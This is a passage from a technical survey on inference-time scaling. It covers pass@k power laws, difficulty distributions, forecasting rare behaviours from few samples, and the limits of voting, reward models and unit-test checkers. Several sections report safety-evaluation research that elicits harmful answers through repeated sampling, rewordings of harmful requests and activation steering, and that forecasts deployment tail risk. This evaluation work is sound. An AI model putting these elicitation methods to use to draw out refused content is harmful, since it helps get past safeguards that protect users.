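The power law disappears if the hard tail is missing. If every success rate is at least 1%, the average failure rate after 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%. Even without a strict lower limit on success rates, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that average failure falls faster than any power law if hard problems become scarce quickly enough as the success rate p approaches zero. Specifically, their density must be at most C·exp(−c/p^α) for some positive constants C, c and α. Schaeffer and colleagues found both outcomes in a second dataset, which covers repeated attempts to elicit output that models normally refuse to give. Most models followed a power law, and the one exception had no hard tail.

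Problems with a success rate of exactly zero have the opposite effect, because they put a ceiling on coverage. Bay and Yearick show that if a fraction π₀ of the problems is impossible for the model, coverage converges to 1 − π₀. Suppose 10% of problems are impossible and the failure rate on the others halves with every tenfold increase in samples. If the total failure rate starts at 50%, it then falls to 30%, 20%, 15% and 12.5%. Coverage gains 20 percentage points, then 10, 5 and 2.5, and the curve flattens toward 90%.

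GPT-5's coverage of FrontierMath, which rose by less with every doubling of the runs, has roughly this form. However, the same results would fit a set with no impossible problems but many whose success rates are around one in a million. The difference matters little in practice to a user who can do only a few thousand runs.

### Levi's memorisation model

A few months earlier, *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had reached the same mathematics in a physicist's style, by deriving the curve from a deliberately simplified model. It assumes an AI model that has memorised every correct answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it. The chance of failure varies between items according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One parameter controls how many items are easy and the other how many are hard. The average failure rate then falls as a power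 law as the number of attempts grows, with the hard-item parameter as its exponent. This is a special case of the first theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues.

Levi fitted the formula to the coverage curves of Brown and colleagues, adding a factor that allows coverage to level off below 100%. The exponent was typically about 0.35, which means that halving the remaining failures takes about seven times as many attempts. Levi also tested the idea on a small image model that made repeated attempts to reproduce pictures from its training data. An attempt counted as a success if its error was below a threshold. The curves matched the predictions.

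The same work contains an alternative explanation in which all problems are equally hard but attempts at them are correlated, so each new attempt adds less than the last. In one version of Levi's formula, the second attempt counts as half of an independent attempt, the third counts as one-third, and so on. A hundred attempts then equal 5.2 independent ones, and ten thousand equal 9.8. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 2.3 effective attempts and multiplies the failure rate by a constant factor, so the failure rate again follows a power law.

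Levi found that both explanations fit the average curves for language models, but results for individual problems can distinguish between them. A model's measured success rates differ between problems by factors of hundreds or thousands, while they would be about the same if all problems were equally hard. Bay and Yearick also estimated that attempts at the same problem are nearly independent. For separate runs with fixed settings, the spread of difficulty is clearly the better explanation.

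### How training changes the tail

The theorems take the distribution of success rates as given, but training changes it. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) presents a model that includes both training and repeated attempts and is simple enough to solve on paper. Each input has a correct average answer and its own level of random noise, which is extremely high for a few inputs. A linear rule learns from N examples, each with a single noisy answer. At test time, the rule's prediction is fixed. Each attempt draws a new noisy answer and succeeds if that answer is close enough to the prediction. In a language model, the output varies and the correct answer stays fixed, but Levi shows that this reversal does not affect the exponent.

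In this model, average failure is approximately the sum of two power laws:

failure ≈ P·k^(−β) + Q(N)·k^(−γ(N)).

The first term comes from inputs that are intrinsically noisy, and more training doesn't remove it. The second term comes from errors in what the rule has learned, which make inputs of moderate difficulty behave like very hard ones. The second term's exponent, γ(N), is inversely proportional to the rule's average squared error, so it rises as the training set grows. At large k, the term with the smaller exponent dominates.

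Suppose, for example, that β is 3, that γ(N) starts at 1 and that each doubling of the training set halves the error. After one doubling, γ(N) and the measured exponent are both 2. After two doublings, γ(N) is 4, but the measured exponent stops at 3. Training therefore makes repeated attempts more productive until the exponent reaches a limit set by the task. Further training still lowers the failure rate, but it no longer makes the curve steeper. Levi derives a rule for dividing a budget between training and attempts, which is to spend on training until the exponent is near its limit and then on attempts.

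Levi tested the prediction on an image-classification task in which people disagreed about the labels, and on GSM8K. In the GSM8K test, a large language model wrote solutions to the training problems, and a much smaller model learned from between 10 and 6,309 of these solutions. The smaller model's exponent rose with the number of examples and then levelled off, as predicted. The exponents also rise in the Pythia family, although those models differ in size and their exponents show no sign of levelling off.

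Extending results from the linear model to current language models is a large step. Levi's analysis of training assumes that β is greater than 2, whereas the Pythia exponents are between 0.19 and 0.37. Levi also treats the intrinsic difficulty of a task as fixed, but notes that a stronger model may make the task simpler, which would move the limit. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes, could change the tail in other ways.

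### Logarithmic returns to deliberation

These models describe separate attempts, but other arguments predict logarithmic returns to deliberation in general, including a single long search for a good plan. The simplest starts from a tree of possibilities with ten options at every step, which contains 10 one-step plans, 100 two-step plans and a million six-step plans. A planner that examines every plan needs ten times as much compute to look one step further ahead. If each extra step of foresight improves the decision by the same amount, the returns are logarithmic.

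A planner that can judge which options to ignore gains more steps from each increase in compute, but its returns are still logarithmic. If it can narrow ten options to two at each step, a tenfold increase in compute gives it 3.3 more steps instead of one, and the next 3.3 steps require another tenfold increase. The same reasoning applies to designs that combine several components, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components.

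A reasoning model usually follows one path through the tree, with occasional corrections, rather than examining every branch. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes that the number of reasoning tokens should grow in proportion to the complexity of a question, while accuracy falls exponentially. Both proposals are compatible with the tree argument, because the number of runs needed can grow exponentially even when the length of each run does not. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and never corrects itself, a 22-step problem takes only twice as many tokens as an 11-step one, but the chance of a correct run falls from 31% to 10%. If the model can recover from a mistake only by starting over, every additional 22 steps multiplies the number of runs required by about ten.

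This also suggests one way the nearly straight line could arise. Suppose the problems in a benchmark require from 0 to 87 such steps, with equal numbers of problems at each length. With a 90% success rate per step, the problems' success rates would be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to 0.0001, as in the worked example. Real problems are not uniform chains, but if they vary widely in length, their success rates will tend to vary over several orders of magnitude.

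A second argument concerns a planner that draws n random plans and keeps the best. Here the result depends on how the quality of the plans varies. The table gives the expected quality of the best plan for three distributions:

| Plans drawn | Normal distribution (standard deviations above average) | Exponential distribution (multiples of the average) | Heavy-tailed distribution (multiples of the average) |
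|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 89 |

With an exponential distribution, returns are almost exactly logarithmic, at about 2.3 units per tenfold increase in n. With a normal distribution, they grow more slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example, the share of plans better than x falls only as 1/x², so returns follow a power law, and the best plan improves by a factor of about 3.2 per tenfold increase in n.

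A short proof shows how general the logarithmic limit is. Let M(t) be the average of e^(tX) for a single plan of quality X, and suppose it is finite for some positive t. By Jensen's inequality, e raised to t times the expected maximum is at most the expected value of e^(t·max). That value is at most the sum of the n separate averages, which is n·M(t). Taking logarithms gives

expected maximum ≤ (ln n + ln M(t)) / t.

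For a fixed t, the right-hand side grows only logarithmically with n. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best choice of t gives an upper bound of √(2 ln n). The inequality gives no finite bound for heavy-tailed distributions, because M(t) is infinite for every positive t.

Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. Suppose a researcher pursues lines of inquiry one at a time, starting with the most promising, and each takes the same amount of effort. If the second is worth half as much as the first, the third is worth a third as much as the first, and so on, total progress grows logarithmically. But if each is worth half as much as the one before it, total progress never exceeds twice the value of the first.

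### Conditions for better returns

The arguments depend on assumptions that do not always hold. One exception is heavy-tailed plan quality, though it helps only a planner that can recognise an exceptional plan before trying it. A planner that judges plans by a noisy score may instead pick the one whose score is most inflated by error. Another exception is a problem in which each further step of foresight is worth more. If the tenth step ahead is worth far more than the first, equal increases in depth can bring growing gains.

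The most general exception is a problem that can be divided into parts with a check after each. For example, a plan might have twelve steps, with ten options at each step and only one correct. Searching for the whole plan takes up to 10¹² tries. If the planner can check after every three steps whether it is on the right path, it needs at most 1,000 tries for each of four stages, or 4,000 in total. With checks at this interval, ten times as much compute allows a plan ten times as long. Unlike independent attempts, serial reasoning can use such checks.

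How much current models benefit from this is an empirical matter. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, tested whether continuing a run is any better than starting afresh. They divided the work of proving a theorem into discovery, in which the model finds a workable strategy, and execution, in which it turns the strategy into a complete proof. They measured compute in blocks of 200,000 output tokens. If a model finds a strategy with probability α in each block and completes the proof within ℓ blocks of finding it with probability ε(ℓ), its chance of success after K blocks is

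s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)^(k−1) · ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K.

If one block is always enough for execution, then ε(1) = 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ. Eight blocks of continued reasoning then have the same chance of success as eight separate one-block attempts. If execution often takes longer, a single long run is more likely to succeed. Suppose α is 5% and the model has a 50% chance of finishing in the block where it finds the strategy, and always finishes by the end of the next. One eight-block run succeeds 32% of the time, whereas eight separate one-block attempts produce at least one success 18% of the time.

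The researchers tested four models on 57 olympiad problems, with three runs per problem. To estimate execution time separately, they gave each model a sketch of a correct strategy in at most 25 words and recorded how long it took to complete the proof. With the sketch, GPT-5.5 finished 162 of 171 proofs within one block and 168 within eight. The formula for fresh attempts predicted the results of GPT-5.5's longer runs with a typical error of 2.4 solved runs out of 171 and was nearly as accurate for GPT-5.4, which suggests that thinking for longer worked much like trying again for these two models.

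Claude Opus 4.8 gained more from continuing. The fresh-attempt formula was typically off by 7.2 solved runs for the model's eight-block runs, and including the measured execution times reduced the error to 2.9. For the fourth model, Muse Spark 1.2, the error fell only from 8.3 to 6.3. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the proofs, and a panel of olympiad medallists agreed with its verdict on 48 of the 50 they checked. The long runs alternated between criticism and revision, so the results may not apply to uninterrupted reasoning.

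When continuing a run behaves like trying again, the earlier explanation of coverage also applies to the length of a run. Success on each problem approaches its limit exponentially, but because problems vary in difficulty, the average across them rises slowly. The advantage that Hasan and colleagues found for longer runs does not necessarily change that shape. Once a run is long enough to complete any strategy it finds, additional blocks only provide more chances of finding one. If strategies are rare, each block of a long run is worth at most 1/ε(1) times as much as a separate one-block attempt. When ε(1) is similar across problems, this reduces the compute needed by a roughly constant factor, which shifts the curve sideways without making it steeper. Longer runs can also raise the ceiling if some problems have proofs that cannot fit into one block, since separate one-block attempts will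 never solve them.

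## Forecasting many attempts from few

Drawing thousands of samples per problem is too expensive for most tests, but a popular model may answer billions of queries a day. Behavior that never appears in a hundred trials, whether solving a hard task or giving a harmful answer, may still appear in deployment. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. At a temperature of zero, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 samples per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

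A small sample cannot directly measure a very low success rate. If a model's success rate on a problem is one in a thousand, it has a 90% chance of failing a hundred times in a row. If the rate is one in a million, the chance is 99.99%. A hundred failures therefore barely distinguish the two cases. Over 10,000 attempts, however, the model would almost certainly succeed at least once in the first case, but would have only a 1% chance of doing so in the second.

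Forecasting methods are meant to get around this limit by combining information from many problems. They estimate how many harder problems there are from the ones a model sometimes solves, assuming that the pattern continues below the lowest measurable success rate.

### Fitting a straight line

The simplest method is to draw, say, 100 samples per problem, estimate pass@k for every k from 1 to 100, plot the estimates on two logarithmic axes and extend the best-fitting straight line. In Brown and colleagues' formula, the vertical axis shows the negative logarithm of coverage, so the forecast never exceeds 100%. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested a version that fits a power law to coverage itself. This version often forecast coverage above 100%, so their comparison may understate how well straight-line fits work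 in general.

Their statistical objections apply to both versions. Ordinary least squares treats the points on the chart as independent and equally precise, but all of them come from the same samples. For a single problem with at least one success and one failure, the estimate at one value of k determines the estimates at all the others. The points also differ greatly in precision. With 100 samples of a problem that has a 1% success rate, the standard error is 1 percentage point for pass@1 and 48 points for pass@100.

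The early part of a curve can also be misleading. Suppose the failure rate after k attempts is 0.7/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The first term is much larger at the start, and the failure rate falls from 80% after one attempt to 15% after ten. A power law fitted to those two points predicts a failure rate of 0.5% after 1,000 attempts. The actual rate is 5.1%, because by then the second term, which shrinks more slowly, accounts for nearly all the failures.

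### Fitting the distribution of success rates

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates instead, since their theorems show that the rates closest to zero determine coverage at large k. They choose a flexible family of distributions, such as a beta distribution whose upper limit can be below 1. They then count the successes on each problem and sort the problems into bins by success rate. With 100 samples per problem, the lowest bin runs from 0 to 1% and contains every problem with no successes. The fit uses only the number of problems in each bin, so it doesn't need the exact rates in the lowest one. They pick the distribution that makes the observed bin counts most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over it to forecast pass@k.

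The researchers tested the method on artificial data with a known power-law exponent, which they tried to recover from small samples of 64 or 128 problems. The relative error was about a tenth of the straight-line fit's, which is equivalent to needing 100 to 10,000 times less compute for the same accuracy. The test favoured the method because the artificial success rates came from beta distributions, one of the families the researchers fitted. It also measured the error in the exponent rather than in coverage.

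Kazdan and colleagues found that the binning step puts too much weight on success rates near zero, which makes forecasts of coverage too low. Their own method omits the bins. It assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and calculates the probability of s successes in b attempts as

C(b, s) · B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, a standard integral. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts on all the problems most likely, and then forecast

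pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

This beta-binomial method needs no special treatment for problems with no successes, and it allows the number of attempts to differ between problems. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts counts as stronger evidence of difficulty than zero in ten.

### More samples for the hard problems

Because the number of attempts can vary, Kazdan and colleagues can spend most of the budget on hard problems. They give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the problem with the fewest attempts. A problem that the model solves half the time gets about two attempts, then no more until the model has solved every other problem once.

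The researchers justify this rule with a calculation for a simpler estimator. If the success rates were known, the best number of samples for a problem with rate p would be proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)). For a forecast of pass@1,000, a problem with a success rate of 0.05% would get about 29 times as many samples as one with a rate of 0.5%. The model will almost certainly solve the easier problem within 1,000 attempts, so measuring its rate more precisely would hardly change the forecast.

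In one simulation, the researchers spread the success rates of 64 problems evenly between 0 and 1 and forecast pass@1,000 from 256 samples in total. The table shows the typical errors (the square roots of the mean squared errors they report).

| Method | Equal samples per problem | More samples for hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binned beta fit | 17 points | 5 points |
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

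An even spread is a special case of the beta distribution, so the beta-binomial method's central assumption held exactly in this test. The researchers also used real data from MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests), with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. They forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000 from budgets of one to 100 samples per problem. Their method had the lowest error in nearly every setting, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. They could not isolate how much the sampling rule contributed on real data. In simulations, the rule helped most when a few problems were much harder than the rest and made little difference when most problems were hard.

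A beta distribution can still be the wrong shape. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* checks the fit on GSM8K, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved one problem in 0.13% of its attempts and every other problem in more than 20%. The beta-binomial fit implied that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure was about 0.2%, because the smooth curve gave almost no weight to a single very hard problem. On MATH, the method instead overestimated the failure rate, by 33% for one model and 43% for another.

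### From a test set to deployment

In deployment, most attempts are different queries from different users, not repeated tries at one problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore forecast how dangerous the worst of many queries will be. They define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For each test query, they compute a score, −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line relating each of the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above it, and extend the line to rarer queries.

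For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least one in 10,000. The negative logarithm of this minimum probability falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The method assumes it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The minimum probability is then about 0.2% for the riskiest 0.01% of queries and 1.7% for the riskiest 0.001%. A developer could therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, even if the behaviour never appeared in testing.

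The method uses a straight line because it assumes that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution. It also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

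In most of these tests, "the behaviour" was one specific harmful sentence, because the researchers could calculate its probability without sampling. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much higher, which left less room for large errors.

### When users' queries change

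Jones and colleagues did not test what happens if deployment queries differ from test queries, and even small differences could matter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. If a test set lacks a phrasing that later becomes common, a forecast based on it could be too low by several orders of magnitude. Attackers make this more likely because they look for phrasings that work.

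Evidence from ordinary ChatGPT use is more reassuring. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next response in users' past conversations with earlier OpenAI models. They used its rate of misbehaviour to forecast the rate after release, then compared the two. For GPT-5.4, the change in users' conversations since GPT-5.2 threw the forecast off by at most a factor of about 2.5 for any of the 20 behaviours tracked. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, apparently mainly because the test environment differed from the real one. Using public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

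However, Williams and colleagues counted misbehaviour directly and did not extrapolate to rarer events, where a few unusual queries could matter much more. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

### Limits of extrapolation

Many distributions of difficulty fit the same counts of successes, so a curve that fits well within the sampled range may still forecast poorly beyond it. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* measures this uncertainty with the samples that Brown and colleagues released. For each set of problems, the table gives the coverage at 1,000 attempts and the full range of values compatible with smaller samples.

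| Problems and model | Coverage at 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 samples per problem | Range from 64 samples per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 96.9% | 92.4% to over 99.9% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

In the second row, 16 samples per problem leave the failure rate uncertain by a factor of more than 2,600. Taking 64 samples removes most of the uncertainty in all four cases. These ranges assume so many problems that chance has no effect on the counts. For a simulated benchmark of ordinary size with success rates like those in the first row, a cautious 95% interval from 16 samples per problem ran from 58% to almost 100%.

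Researchers have tested these forecasts only over limited ranges. Kazdan and colleagues had 10,000 attempts per problem, so they could not measure success rates much below one in 10,000. They note that AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, while forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require a millionfold extrapolation.

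### Getting more from cheap runs

Another approach is to make rare events more common and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original, the original model's rate is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. The method could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

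In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of extreme behaviour using only the model's responses. They search in stages, starting each stage from the prompts that produced the most extreme behaviour in the previous one, then multiply the proportions of prompts that pass each stage. If three stages each keep 10% of the prompts, the estimated probability is one in a thousand. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. The result applies to prompts from their own artificial distribution and does not show how often real users would see the behaviour.

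The cost of testing has also led the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, to release a tool that stops sampling once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool saved 57% to 97% of planned runs in trials on public benchmarks. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since testers may be looking for a single rare success.

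Cheap runs of small models can also help predict the results of large ones. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a single formula for pass@k that combines training compute C with the number of attempts:

ln(−ln pass@k) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ ln C ln k.

The last term allows extra attempts to help more as training compute grows, as they did in the researchers' HumanEval results.

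Such formulas are hard to fit when small models score close to zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) therefore give the models varying amounts of help, such as part of a worked solution. They fit one curve to accuracy as a function of model size and help, then use it to predict how a larger model would score without help. Across several model families and three benchmarks, this reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. These forecasts are for larger models rather than more attempts, but van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that extra attempts could also serve as help.

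## Experiments in which the right answer has to be picked out

Two of the five tasks that Brown and colleagues studied, GSM8K and MATH, have no checker that a user could run on a new problem. For these, the researchers tested three ways of choosing one final answer from the samples. A majority vote returns the most common final answer. Best-of-N selection uses a reward model, a model trained to score answers, and returns the highest-scoring answer. The third method is a vote in which each sample counts in proportion to its score.

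Higher coverage barely raised the accuracy of the selected answers. As the number of samples per MATH problem grew from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Its chance of choosing a correct answer when one was available therefore fell from 49% to 42%. All three selection methods levelled off at around 100 samples.

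### Majority voting

A vote among many samples converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose the correct answer to a problem appears in 30% of samples, one particular wrong answer appears in 40%, and the rest are scattered among many other wrong answers. With 100 samples, coverage is practically 100%, but the vote is right only about 11% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample. With 1,000 samples, the vote is almost never right. If the two percentages are swapped, the vote is right about 89% of the time with 100 samples and almost always with 1,000.

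Voting accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling. Rare correct answers keep raising coverage but are too few to change the vote.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how quickly the vote settles. If a model can give m different answers and the most common one leads the next by a margin γ, then K votes return it with probability at least

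1 − (m − 1)·exp(−Kγ²/2).

With ten possible answers and a lead of 20 percentage points, 400 votes are enough for 99.7% certainty. A two-point lead would require 40,000. The bound is conservative, and Bay and Yearick conclude that a vote usually settles within a few dozen samples. Voting requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so it is of little use for programs or proofs.

### Reward-model selection

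A reward model can pick out a correct answer that appears only once, but it can also give a high score to a wrong one. More samples make it more likely that at least one is a wrong answer with an especially high score.

For example, suppose 20% of samples are correct and score high, while 0.5% contain a flawed argument that scores even higher. All other samples score lower than both. Best-of-N selection succeeds if there is at least one correct sample and none with the flawed argument. This happens 20% of the time with one sample, 85% with ten, 61% with a hundred and less than 1% with a thousand. On other problems, no wrong answer outscores the correct ones, and accuracy keeps rising with more samples. A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of problem can show a plateau like the one on MATH.

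Best-of-N also depends on a single extreme score, which makes the result noisy. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) reduces the noise by repeatedly drawing subsets of the samples, finding the highest-scoring answer in each, and returning the answer that wins most often. On a set of mathematics questions, an idealised version that used the exact probability of each answer winning scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher than best-of-N, with ArmoRM, the reward model from Brown and colleagues' experiment, scoring the answers. The method still fails when a wrong answer wins most often.

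The weighted vote has a similar limit. If a wrong answer appears in 40% of samples and the correct one in 1%, the correct one wins only if its average score is more than 40 times the wrong answer's.

Brown and colleagues read correct GSM8K solutions by hand and found that most contained valid reasoning. A good verifier could recognise that reasoning, so better selection should be possible.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

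Even an accurate checker can limit the benefit of more samples. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, and 1% of a model's samples on a problem are correct. Out of 10,000 samples, the checker accepts all 100 correct ones and about 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted answers are right. The proportion is the same with a million samples.

In general, if a share p of samples is correct and the checker accepts a share f of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

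p / (p + f(1 − p)).

With f = 1%, this is 92% when p is 10%, 50% when p is 1%, and 9% when p is 0.1%. The checker is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where the additional coverage comes from.

The table shows the effect on a whole benchmark in the earlier example, where success rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1. The user submits the first answer that the checker accepts.

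| Samples | Coverage | Delivered accuracy if 1% of wrong answers pass | Delivered accuracy if 0.1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 31.8% | 31.0% | 31.7% |
| 100 | 56.2% | 48.1% | 55.2% |
| 1,000 | 80.2% | 50.4% | 72.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.6% | 50.4% | 74.0% |

Delivered accuracy follows coverage closely at first, then levels off once most of the remaining problems have success rates below the checker's error rate. In this example, cutting the checker's error rate to a tenth raises the ceiling by 24 points, about as much as taking ten times as many samples adds to coverage in the middle of its range.

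Rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a checker randomly rejects nine out of ten correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, a user needs about ten times as many samples to reach the same accuracy, but the maximum achievable accuracy doesn't change.

### Resampling with imperfect tests

In *Inference Scaling FLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. They used the original unit tests as the checker, and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the much more thorough tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. The small model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also rounded every number down to an integer, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

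Weaker models produced more of these false positives. The share of passing programs that were correct rose almost linearly with a model's single-attempt accuracy. This limits how much resampling can improve a weak model's accuracy. Suppose 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, and a strong model is right 85% of the time in a single attempt. More attempts make the weak model more likely to pass the tests, but they cannot raise its accuracy to 85%. For this reason, several models in the study could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited resampling.

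Brown and colleagues found that weaker models could outperform GPT-4o on programming tasks when given enough samples. However, they used the benchmark's own tests both to select a program and to grade it, so their comparison could not detect incorrect programs that passed the tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also describe a simple model of the process, with values based on Llama 3.1 8B and HumanEval+. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A single attempt is right 56% of the time. Among programs that pass the tests, 96% are correct on easy tasks but only 37% on hard ones, so even unlimited resampling raises overall accuracy to only 72%.

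The best number of attempts is even lower if wrong programs do harm. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy in this model is to stop after two attempts. By the third, nearly all the unsolved tasks are hard ones, on which a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. The researchers also measured this directly, with 200 samples per task from four models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, and when the harm was large enough, it was zero.

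These results come from short programming tasks, and tasks with especially poor tests account for much of the effect. The argument about the ceiling applies to any checker that accepts some wrong answers, but the ceiling's height depends on the checker and the model.

### Faulty test suites

Tests for larger programming tasks also have faults, and Brown and colleagues looked into what caused the ones they found in SWE-bench Lite and CodeContests.

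In SWE-bench Lite, the unreliable tests sometimes failed even the benchmark's reference solutions. They could also pass a faulty program by luck. Two of the issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solutions sort the items, but some of the model's programs did not, and those programs passed only when the items happened to be in the expected order. Drawing more samples makes such a lucky pass more likely.

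The CodeContests faults had two main causes. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. The benchmark's developers also created many test inputs by automatically altering existing ones, and some of the new inputs broke the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number. In both cases, a correct program passes only if it also happens to produce the expected output. Extra samples make such a match more likely, so part of the rise in coverage on these problems may reflect luck with the tests.

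When no tests exist, a model can write them, but it may repeat the mistakes in the programs it is checking. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines programming problems whose descriptions contain a false premise, with 64 candidate programs for each problem. Using more than five model-written tests did little to reduce wrong selections, because the tests also reflected the false premise.

### Combining many weak verifiers

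One response is to combine verifiers that make different mistakes. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, and a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. An answer it accepts has a 31% chance of being correct. If three such verifiers all accept an answer, the chance is 88% when their errors are independent, but still 31% when they always make the same errors.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a system built on this principle. Its verifiers are 33 open reward models and language models prompted as judges. Weaver converts their scores into yes-or-no verdicts, discards the least informative verifiers and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree, treating their errors as independent. It then calculates the probability that each answer is correct, giving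 more weight to the more accurate verifiers. The method needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions.

The researchers drew 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B for each question in MATH500 and three multiple-choice sets (GPQA Diamond, MMLU College and MMLU Pro).

| Method | Average accuracy on the four sets |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Single reward model with the best public ranking | 72.7% |
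| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Oracle verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver picked a correct answer for about 95% of the questions that had a correct answer among the samples, compared with 79% for majority voting. It also kept improving with more samples after voting had levelled off. An unweighted average did poorly, which shows how much Weaver's weights matter.

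Running so many verifiers takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a verifier with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute used for verification by 99.97%. Weaver was less successful on harder mathematics problems from AIMO 2024, where few of the samples were correct. The gains from adding verifiers also shrank, because the verifiers tended to make the same errors on hard questions.

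A verifier may also succeed partly because it could have answered the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests this on questions about videos. On one benchmark, a verifier scored about one point higher when it answered the questions itself than when it chose among another model's answers. In other cases, choosing did better. Comparing a selection method only with majority voting can therefore overstate the benefit of the extra samples.

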